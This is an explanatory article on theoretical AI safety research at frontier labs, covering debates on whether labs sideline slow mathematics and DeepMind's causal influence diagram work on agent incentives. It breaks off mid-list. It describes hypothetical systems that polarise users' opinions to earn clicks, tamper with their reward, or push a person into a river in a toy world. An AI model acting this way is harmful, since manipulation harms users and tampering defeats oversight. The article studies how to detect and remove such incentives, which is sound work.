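# Theoretical and conceptual safety research inside frontier AI companies

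## The claim that AI companies leave no room for slow mathematics

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general AI models. Three of the best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, began in London as DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 and makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. All three employ people to do safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that nobody at the company intended. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

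The main result of empirical safety research is a measurement. A team might train a language model to misbehave on purpose, then test whether a second model can detect this by reading the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The main results of theoretical safety research are formal definitions, theorems or proofs. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, have proved which variables an AI agent could benefit from influencing, given a diagram of cause and effect in its environment. Conceptual safety research clarifies problems, risks or plans mainly by argument rather than by proof or experiment. A typical product is a threat model, an account of the steps by which an AI system could come to cause serious harm. These categories overlap, and many theorems are published with a small experiment.

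In the early and middle 2010s, much of AI safety research consisted of mathematics about hypothetical agents. Once language models gave researchers something to experiment on, most of them turned to experiments. Some people also think the older style of work cannot survive inside the companies that build the models.

### The argument, step by step

A slow mathematical agenda is a research programme of several years that aims at definitions and theorems and need not show early use on current models. The exclusion claim holds that the way labs choose, staff and judge research keeps such agendas out. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

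1. A lab always has a current model to hand. A safety idea that someone can test on it this month has an obvious advantage over an idea that nobody can test yet.
2. Models change fast, so a project has to finish, or at least show something, before the model under it goes out of date.
3. Somebody senior has to approve the salaries and the computing time, and that person has to understand what the company gets in return.
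4. A slow mathematical agenda does badly on all of these counts for years, even when it is going well.
5. So labs never start it, or start it and give it no staff, or close it before it pays off.

None of the writers discussed below makes the whole argument. It combines claims that different people have published for different purposes, and the links between those claims deserve as much suspicion as the claims themselves.

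The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Steps one to four support the conclusion that slow mathematics will be rare in labs, but a research area can compete badly for resources and still get a few positions. Theorists are also cheap by these companies' standards because they need little computing time, and a firm that can afford to train a frontier model can afford four mathematicians. Concluding that labs will have no slow mathematics at all requires a further reason why a lab would not tolerate even a small amount of it.

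### Easy problems and the people who stay with them

The published argument most similar to the first two steps is a selection argument that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside the labs, made in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He imagines two newcomers with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a supervision method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. He gets some results, though only toy ones. He feels he is making progress, his funders agree, and he carries on.

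Wentworth argues that because it is much easier to measure whether Bob has produced something than whether his work makes anyone safer, Bob is rewarded for producing something. Across a field, this leaves mostly people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable. Wentworth allows that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. He assumes, and says he will not argue, that most of the field is "streetlighting", a term that refers to the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is. He offers an explanation for this pattern but no figures.

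Alice and Bob live on training programmes and short grants, so their story may only partly apply to mathematicians at AI companies. Inside a company, a research manager takes the grantmaker's place, and the pressure against slow work could be weaker or stronger. A salaried mathematician does not have to win a new grant every few months, but a manager can move that mathematician to another team in an afternoon, which no grantmaker can do.

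The post's passage about labs concerns how a chief executive chooses between models of risk, not whether companies leave room for slow mathematics. In it, a hypothetical chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose account, on a loose reading, implies that racing might sometimes be good. Sam adopts Paul's account as company doctrine and keeps racing. Wentworth does not go on to argue that this choice affects research funding, but it might well reduce funding for some research, because a company that has officially adopted the more comfortable model has less reason to pay for work that matters only under the other one.

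Wentworth also doesn't use "hard" to mean "mathematical". Bob's easy topic is debate, which has theorems behind it. The people Wentworth describes as making progress on the hard problems are mostly physicists, like those who attended the theory conference ILLIAD, but he adds that he doesn't mean only theorists ever make progress. His remaining explanations concern researchers and have little to do with employers. He thinks newcomers flinch from a problem that offers no starting point, then find a reason to work on an easier one. He also says the field recruits heavily from student clubs, while the core problems need something like the skill of a physics postdoc. If he is right about that, a lab could remove all its deadlines and still find nobody to work on a slow research agenda.

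### Problems that company leaders can see

The closest source for the third step, that someone senior has to understand what the money buys, is Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025 on LessWrong, a public forum used by many alignment researchers. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, which makes them unlikely to release a system, or let others release it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the system without noticing that the problem is unsolved. Dai grants that legibility is a spectrum.

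On this argument, work on legible problems could have low or even negative value. Solving one removes a reason to delay a release, so the release comes sooner and leaves less time for illegible problems, which nobody in charge can see. The most useful thing to do with an illegible problem may be to make it legible.

Dai's argument is about decisions to deploy. Dai does not discuss which projects a lab staffs, how long it lets them run or how it judges them, and the problems Dai has in mind are often philosophical ones that are not expected to yield theorems. One remark comes closer to the claim that companies exclude slow mathematics. Dai says that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss, and so neglect, problems that leaders cannot see. Dai gives no evidence for this from inside a company. The discussion under the post contains a little, quoting a philosopher who thought such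 problems important but saw "not much of an appetite among AI researchers" for the work.

Dai began thinking about this after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in the field, but felt inexplicably bad about the news. Dai's eventual explanation was that more philosophers would help if they worked on the problems that are still illegible. A commenter replied that one way to make such a problem legible is to think about it and then go to work at Anthropic, where the employees will hear about it. A company can therefore be willing to hire someone whose subject its leaders do not yet understand, but a single appointment is little evidence of what that person may do after arriving.

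Two objections in the comments also apply to the claim that AI companies exclude slow mathematics. One commenter doubts that visible problems stop anyone from proceeding, and points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" incident. If leaders proceed despite problems they understand, making a problem understandable may not lead to much research on it either. The same commenter suggests that easily understood problems may generally be the more important ones, in which case many obscure problems are neglected for good reason. The exclusion claim leaves open whether the mathematics that companies keep out is good work.

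Dai also paraphrases a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist, that the legible problem sometimes has to be solved first. Researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. On this view, a lab that assigns its researchers to current models is preparing for the harder problem.

### The 2026 thread on how few people work on alignment

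Christiano's own views came out at more length a few months later. On 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) wrote on LessWrong, in *PSA*, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called the post's title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed the claim to people working directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human.

Nguyen and Barnett's short list names the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a research bet of Christiano's, and probably Sequent, an organisation that had become public the day before. It also names parts of Google DeepMind, for "agent foundations work, some debate work" (agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents), and some scattered people at universities or on their own. The list ends with a row of question marks. Nguyen and Barnett think most of the remaining safety community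 does indirect work such as capability evaluations, risk assessment, policy and demonstrations.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies on the post's list, and it is there largely for theory. Its inclusion is an apparent counterexample to the bluntest form of the claim that AI companies leave no room for slow mathematics, in a post one might expect to see cited in support of that claim. The counterexample is weak. Nguyen and Barnett say that they have no strong opinion on where to draw the line and that neither of them works on alignment. One commenter could not see why debate should count if other work on present-day training does not, given that debate only produces a training signal and does not scale without limit. Another thought that teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI also belonged on the list.

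The fullest reply appears to be by Christiano, since a later comment names him. He estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, if that includes work on supervision methods that scale, how training generalises, interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. He thinks leaving out the incremental work stretches the definition. He agrees that, although some effort has gone into methods meant to hold at any level of capability, far more has gone into incremental improvements. He also thinks that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community "predictably" underrate foundational work, and that there is a real chance the other methods will break down if AI progress accelerates sharply.

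He is describing the whole field, not the labs. He attributes the imbalance to a research judgement, not to office politics or quarterly plans: people increasingly expect to align slightly superhuman systems first and build on that. Another commenter argues that theoretical alignment is "in a slump" because nobody can see how it applies to language models. Engineers built capable systems by trial and error with little understanding of intelligence, so people now expect to achieve alignment the same way. Christiano replies that the Alignment Research Center's theory fits well enough, since its methods are meant for use on language models. He adds that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves and the real problems get closer.

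The thread then turns to the history of technology. Canning came about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. One participant offers general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein worked it out from principle and physicists spent the next century confirming it. The best argument for theory is that understanding lets people get something right on the first attempt. Trial and error is a poor method if one error with a superintelligent system could be the last. But if the trial-and-error side is right, a lab that declines to fund slow mathematics may be making a sound bet. Outsiders couldn't tell that lab from one whose habits had driven the mathematicians out.

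### Three versions of the claim, and five facts to look for

The claim that AI companies leave no room for slow mathematics could mean that they do none. One well-documented programme is enough to refute that version of the claim.

The more modest exception version holds that slow mathematics exists at AI companies, but only under unusual conditions, such as a patient patron or a team that predates the commercial race. A single programme cannot refute this. But the claim becomes irrefutable if its defenders can call the conditions behind any counterexample unusual. It is meaningful only if it specifies conditions that an observer can also look for in other teams, including teams that closed.

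In the no-effect version of the claim, theorists work in labs, publish and keep their jobs, but the company trains and releases its models just as it would have without them. This could be true even of a lab that employs many mathematicians. Assessing the claim also requires a comparison with experimental safety research, because many experimental papers presumably never affect a released model either.

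Five facts about a case show which of these versions it bears on:

1. Whether staff did the work as their job. A university co-author, an intern or an employee writing at weekends reveals much less about how a lab staffs research.
2. How many years it ran. A theorem that somebody proved over one summer is theory, but it is not a slow agenda.
3. Whether its main output was formal. Several years of good conceptual argument would be interesting for other reasons.
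4. Whether it had to show early use. If managers let the theorists continue only because every paper came with a demonstration on a current model, the case supports the exclusion claim more than it damages it.
5. Whether it changed training or release.

Salaried staff, several years of work, formal results and no demand for early use would together refute the absence version. Only the fifth fact bears on the no-effect version. Author lists, dates and the papers themselves settle the first three facts fairly well, but the other two depend on decisions that companies mostly do not publish. A result with no reported use may have gone unused, or the company may have used it without saying so. One participant in the 2026 thread remarks that people inside labs probably have relevant private information but also extra incentives to see things a certain way. Another complains that the companies share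 much less than they used to.

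## Causal influence diagrams at Google DeepMind

In a paper dated September 2019, four DeepMind researchers proposed using diagrams to work out what any system that pursues an objective would gain from knowing and what it would gain from controlling, without needing to know how the system works inside. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) contains definitions, theorems and worked examples, but no experiments. Over the next four years, Tom Everitt of DeepMind and a changing group of co-authors, many of them at Oxford, built a small theory on it.

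A causal influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities whose arrows show what causes what and what the agent observes. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good choices. DeepMind researchers instead used them to predict what a machine learning system would do if it became good at achieving its objective.

### Nodes, arrows and d-separation

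Chance nodes represent things the environment determines, such as the weather. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Arrows represent direct causal influence and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node also means that the agent can observe the node it comes from when choosing.

The diagram leaves out all quantities. An analyst has to add probabilities to turn it into a computable model, and many different models fit the same diagram.

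The running example in the 2019 paper is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system can't observe. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that another program computes from the step count. The step count is useful, but the distance estimate is useless because it adds no further information about physical activity.

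The general test for this is called d-separation. It asks whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what the observer already knows. The analyst traces every route between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks each variable in the middle of the route:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes unless the observer knows B. A burglar sets off an alarm and the alarm makes the security company call. To someone who already knows that the alarm rang, the call is no further evidence of a burglar.
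- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless the observer knows B. Physical activity raises both the step count and fitness, so the step count is evidence about fitness until someone measures the activity itself.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if the observer knows B or something B causes. Burglars and small earthquakes have nothing to do with each other. But if the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

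If every route between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and they are independent whatever probabilities the analyst assigns. If any route is open, they are d-connected, and at least one choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

### Four questions about an agent

The 2019 paper had two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives. The January 2020 preprint *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* added a concept for a decision's influence on utility through a particular variable. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, Everitt, Carey and colleagues merged the two lines of work, renamed most of the concepts and presented four of them. The theorems cover agents that make a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, meaning a rule for what the agent does given each possible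 observation.

| Concept | Question about a variable X | What to look for in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | Add an arrow from X to the decision. X must be d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | Delete the arrows from useless observations. A directed path from X to the decision must remain. |
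| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X? | Delete the arrows from useless observations. A directed path from X to a utility node must remain. |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's decision affect its utility by way of X? | There must be a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. |

An observation is useless if it fails the test for value of information, as the walking distance does. A variable can have value of information only if the decision does not affect it. Otherwise, adding an arrow from the variable to the decision would create a loop.

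Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis and date from 1966 and 1986, while the other two concepts are new. The paper illustrates response incentives with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In its hypothetical example, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The system's inputs are the student's high school and gender. Gender has no bearing on grades here, so the analyst deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so every optimal predictor may respond to race even though race is not an input. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, which means that changing the attribute would change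 the decision. Hiding the high school from the system removes the incentive. Designers of a system with a shutdown button would instead want its optimal policy to respond to the button.

The instrumental control incentive needs a more careful definition. Giving the agent full control of X and checking whether it does better won't do, because that is just value of control, and an agent might value control over the weather without having any means of changing it. So the definition uses a nested hypothetical. Let d be some alternative decision, and let X_d be the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Then U(X_d) is the agent's utility when its actual decision affects everything else as usual but X turns out as if the agent had chosen d. Given observations o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

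E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the incentive in a later blog post by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X affects utility.

### Why the control criterion is sound and complete

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a diagram does not meet a criterion, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive, whatever the model's probabilities. Completeness means that if the diagram meets the criterion, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive, so no test that uses the diagram alone can be more accurate.

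To prove soundness for the instrumental control incentive, suppose the diagram has no directed path from the decision through X to utility. Then either the decision does not affect X, so X_d equals X, or X does not affect utility, so replacing X with X_d leaves utility unchanged. In both cases U(X_d) equals U, so the inequality fails and there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. The appendix to *Agent Incentives* builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the variables after it copy that 0 and utility falls from 1 to 0, so this model has the incentive.

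The proofs for the other concepts are harder. Earlier authors had proved the value-of-information criterion sound, but a 1999 attempt to prove it complete was flawed, according to the 2021 paper. That paper gives what its authors believe is the first correct proof of completeness. Two other groups independently found the same result in 2020, after the DeepMind preprint had appeared.

An analyst can therefore rule out an incentive from the diagram alone if the path it requires is missing. If the path is present, the incentive is possible, but the diagram alone cannot confirm it.

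### A recommender that gains by changing its users

The paper's safety example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests and earn clicks. They don't want it to earn clicks by making the user's opinions more extreme.

The diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions feed into a model of those opinions, which the system observes when it chooses posts. The original opinions and the posts together shape the user's influenced opinions. The posts and the influenced opinions determine clicks, which are the utility. Because the diagram contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, it allows an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. The original opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because no arrow leads from the posts to them.

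The paper gives no numbers for this, so here are some invented ones. Of all users, 80% start out moderate and 20% polarised, and the system's model of them is always right. The system shows each user one of two feeds. A balanced feed leaves opinions as they were. A polarising feed makes half of the moderate users polarised and leaves polarised users alone. After that the user clicks on this many posts in every 100 (also invented):

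| Feed | User is moderate when clicking | User is polarised when clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 30 |
| Polarising | 40 | 90 |

For users who start out moderate, the balanced feed gets 50 clicks per 100 posts. The polarising feed gets 40 from the half who stay moderate and 90 from the half who become polarised, an average of 65. For users who start out polarised, the balanced feed gets 30 and the polarising feed gets 90. Showing everyone the polarising feed therefore gets the most clicks. Since 80% of users start out moderate and 20% start out polarised, this policy averages 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 90 = 70 clicks per 100 posts.

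The definition isolates the part of this effect that comes from changing people's opinions. If a moderate user still sees the polarising feed but has the opinions they would have had under the balanced feed, they stay moderate and click 40 times instead of 65. This difference means that the incentive exists, and that 25 of the 65 clicks come from the change in opinions. Moderate users like the polarising feed less than the balanced one.

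Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. In the new diagram, the arrows into utility come from the posts and from the model of the original opinions. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to utility. Without that path, the system has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

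With the same invented numbers, the predictor assigns a moderate user 50 clicks for the balanced feed and 40 for the polarising one. The best policy is now to show moderate users the balanced feed and polarised users the polarising feed, which they already preferred. Actual clicks fall to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58. The company loses 12 clicks per 100 posts, which is a reason it might not adopt the fix.

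A path in the diagram does not guarantee that information has value. Both diagrams allow the model of the user's opinions to have value of information, but under the click reward its value in this example is zero, because the best feed is the same for everybody. Under the predicted-click reward its value is 8 clicks, because without it the system can do no better than show everyone the polarising feed, for a predicted 50 clicks.

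### Three objections to the recommender analysis

The analyst has to know which arrows belong in the diagram, and observing only the agent's choices and their results may not reveal them. The appendix to *Agent Incentives* contains two diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy the agent could follow, although only one has the arrow from X to utility and therefore the incentive.

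Everitt and colleagues grant that the modeller must know the causal relationships, but reply that all causal modelling has this problem and that many of the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrows into the reward, because whoever defines the reward as predicted clicks knows what goes into the prediction. But the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about human psychology, so it doesn't follow from the design. Everitt, Fox and colleagues later gave a stronger reply, citing a result that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. If so, any other method of finding those incentives needs the same causal knowledge, even if it doesn't use a diagram.

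The definitions also assume an optimal agent. A recommender with little data or a weak learning algorithm might never discover that polarised users click more, and the theorems don't cover what it would do instead. Everitt and colleagues treat incentives as one of several influences on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the way the agent connects to its environment. In the 2019 paper, they used incentives only to indicate which pieces of information and which points of influence need extra protection. They also noted there that a real agent may be able to do more than the diagram allows, like a poker player who sneaks a look at the other players' cards. An incentive that looks harmless because the agent cannot act on it may therefore become harmful.

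Even an optimal agent may not act on a formal incentive. Suppose the invented numbers are changed so that the polarising feed converts only 10% of moderate users. It now gets 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45 clicks from them, while the balanced feed still gets 50, so an optimal system rewarded for actual clicks leaves moderate users' opinions alone. The formal incentive remains because the balanced feed would get 48 clicks instead of 50 if opinions turned out as they would under the polarising feed. The test therefore shows only that opinions affect the reward and that the system can affect opinions, which is not enough to establish manipulation.

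A system can also change a variable that it has no incentive to control. Suppose somebody trains the click predictor on users who have already read a whole polarising feed. It will predict 65 clicks for that feed, and the redesigned system will go back to polarising moderate users, although the diagram still has no path through their opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. They also say that instrumental control incentives leave out side effects, so an optimal policy might change a variable in a particular way without any incentive on it. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made the related point that an agent might systematically influence a variable without an incentive if the variable carries information about the agent's utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues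 listed this among the limitations they were studying in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a blog post from about two years after the first papers. By then they had added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a by-product.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) directly addresses the gap between incentive and motive. It defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The two share graphical criteria, so an analyst who has only the diagram can't tell them apart.

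### More decisions and more agents

The 2019 paper is subtitled "Part I" and announces a second part on settings with several decisions and several agents. These extensions came out slowly, as separate papers.

With several decisions, even value of information becomes difficult to assess, because a piece of information can be useful at one decision only for what it lets the agent do at another. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a test in 2000 and proved it sound. The test deletes one useless observation arrow, checks whether that has made another one useless, and repeats until none are left. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the test complete, the first such proof for any test of this kind with several decisions.

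The proof turns a complicated diagram into a more orderly one without changing the value of information in it, then adds probabilities so that the agent can score only by passing on a value it could not have guessed. The proof requires a soluble diagram, in which the agent can always choose the best rule for a decision without knowing what rules it followed at earlier ones. This condition holds whenever the agent remembers everything.

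The theorem covers only value of information, and it excludes the value of an agent remembering its own past decision. If an agent acts twice and both actions affect its utility, the theorem's criterion indicates that seeing the first action could help with the second. It can't, because the agent can fix the first action in advance. When Everitt and colleagues reviewed the theory, the multi-decision results they could report were this criterion and a way of modelling agents that forget.

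When there are several agents, each one's best policy depends on the others'. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) compares diagrams that contain several agents with the game trees usual in game theory. In their progress post, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a shop that sets either a full or a half price, knowing its own stock but not how much the customer wants the product. The customer sees the price but not the stock. The customer might threaten to buy only at a discount, but the threat is empty, because a customer who really wants the product is better off paying full price than going without. In the game tree no part of this game can be solved separately, so the standard method for ruling out empty threats fails to rule this one out. The diagram shows the customer's choice as a separate part, so the analyst can solve it first, find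 that such a customer always buys, and then work out the shop's price.

That work contained no causal reasoning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) added it two years later in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Its diagrams have extra nodes for the rules that agents follow, so an analyst can ask what happens if someone changes one agent's rule before or after the others settle on theirs. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), applies this to AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems. If someone alters a helper so that it approves everything, the supervised system's response depends on whether it has information about the change.

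The four incentive criteria do not carry over cleanly to such settings. All the concepts except the response incentive rest on a hypothetical change to the agent's situation, such as an extra observation, and the single-agent analysis assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. But an opponent who learns that the agent knows more may play more cautiously, so extra information can leave the agent worse off. Everitt and colleagues give an example from machine learning, a common set-up in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, but someone who applied the 2021 theorem to the actor alone would wrongly conclude that it has no instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore adopt a restriction from the 2022 paper *Discovering Agents*, which is to apply the single-decision criterion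 only when nothing else in the system adapts to the hypothetical change.

Most of the people who wrote these extensions did not work at DeepMind. Chris van Merwijk and Ryan Carey listed Oxford as their affiliation, as did everyone on the six-author 2023 journal paper except Everitt. In the 2021 paper on games, Lewis Hammond and James Fox acknowledged British public funding for doctoral students. The 2019 paper, by contrast, lists only DeepMind affiliations. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote it and the 2021 paper.

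### Path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender works because its reward excludes one route by which posts affect clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this into a general method.

Farquhar and colleagues start from what they call delicate state, parts of the world for which a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Nobody wants to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, so the researchers try to remove its incentive to influence them in any direction.

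To do this, the designer chooses a default action or policy, works out what values the delicate variables Z would have taken under it, and scores every possible action using those values. An action a therefore scores U(a, Z_default) instead of the U(a, Z_a) an ordinary agent would get. The proof that this removes the instrumental control incentive on Z consists almost entirely of applying the 2021 theorem. The agent's action no longer affects the Z used in the score, so no directed path leads from the action through Z to utility, and the theorem then implies that there is no such incentive.

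Suppose the balanced feed is the default in the invented example. A moderate user's opinions would stay moderate under that default, so the polarising feed scores 40, the balanced feed scores 50, and the system shows the balanced feed. The predicted-click reward from 2021 is a special case of the method in which the designer freezes the user's preferences at their starting point. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, fit the same pattern.

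Their first test is a toy world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it takes the long one and collects 1. If the person is in the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. The agent does not avoid the delicate variable or try to hold it constant. Carey and colleagues' 2023 tutorial sums up path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change", whereas methods that penalise an agent's impact try to avoid change.

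The second test uses a simulated recommender that other researchers had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and those who click come back more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to try to influence loyalty. Across 100 runs, three versions of the method all slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

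Users' preferences still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random shifted them somewhat, because in this simulation being shown a topic is enough to make a user like it more, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. The paper says that stability seems hard to prove and is an empirical matter of degree, but considers it plausible for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. It also notes that the content a person finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them, in which case a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do so. This is Armstrong and Gorman's objection again, and the paper leaves it to future work.

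To use the method, designers must also draw the diagram, decide which variables are delicate (a moral choice, as the paper acknowledges), and observe at least part of something like a person's beliefs. For effects that unfold over more than one step, no experiment can measure the required quantity without further assumptions, because it concerns a world in which the agent both did and did not take the action. Designers can compute this quantity in a simulation, but a company with real users would have to approximate it.

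The paper reports no trial on a live recommender. The applications Everitt and colleagues listed in their progress post were also all research, consisting of their own analyses of reward tampering and of how learning algorithms react to interruption, and other groups' papers on topics such as making agents indifferent to human intervention. They had released PyCID, a free software library that draws the diagrams, checks the criteria and computes optimal policies.

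## Theorems about what capable agents must know

The criteria for incentives work only if the analyst already knows which part of a system makes decisions. In *Discovering Agents* (August 2022), Kenton, Kumar and four colleagues proposed an experiment to identify that part. Four of the six researchers worked at DeepMind, and a fifth had begun the work there. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

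The definition gives odd results for simple machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, most reinforcement learning systems adapt during training but not afterward, when the policy is frozen. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Language models are a harder case, because they can sometimes respond to a change that a user describes.

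### Finding the agent by experiment

In the paper's smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

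An experimenter who doesn't know where the agent is sees three variables, which are the direction, the position and the score. Each has a mechanism that produces it. The position's mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice, the score's is the likely location of the cheese, and the direction's is whatever rule the mouse follows. The experimenter then does three things:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, give the system time to adjust, and record which other mechanisms respond. If the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1, going left succeeds 70% of the time and the mouse switches to the left. It also switches if the ice starts to carry it the wrong way 75% of the time. The ice and the cheese do not respond to anything.
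2. Find out why the mechanism responds. If the score no longer depends on position, the mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. The score has no further effects, so the mouse's reaction to it cannot be for the sake of something later. That reaction disappears if the mouse's direction no longer affects anything.
3. Label the variables. Direction is a decision because its mechanism adapts for the sake of a consequence. The score is a utility because the mouse adapts to it for its own sake. Position is an ordinary chance variable.

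Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Some are demanding, such as the assumptions that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way. Another assumption fails when a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure then wrongly identifies them as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes; without the score, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility.

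The procedure exposed a problem in the team's earlier work. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender uses a click predictor. If a company trains that predictor on data from past users, a change in how people react to posts changes the predictor, which changes what the recommender learns to show. Under the new definition, the recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the old diagram shows no incentive for it to do so. Kenton and colleagues write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and they restrict that analysis to systems in which only the decisions adapt.

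### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

If agents are systems that adapt when the consequences of their actions change, they presumably need to know something about those consequences to adapt well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (ICLR 2024), Richens and Everitt, both then at Google DeepMind, work out how much they need to know. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment responds to actions. A causal world model also records which variables cause which.

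The proof uses a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. Regret, written δ, is the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine utility. This fits a system that classifies X-rays but not one that steers a robot.
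- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is right everywhere.
- The agent's regret stays within δ after any "local" change to any environment variable, and after any random mixture of such changes. A local change replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
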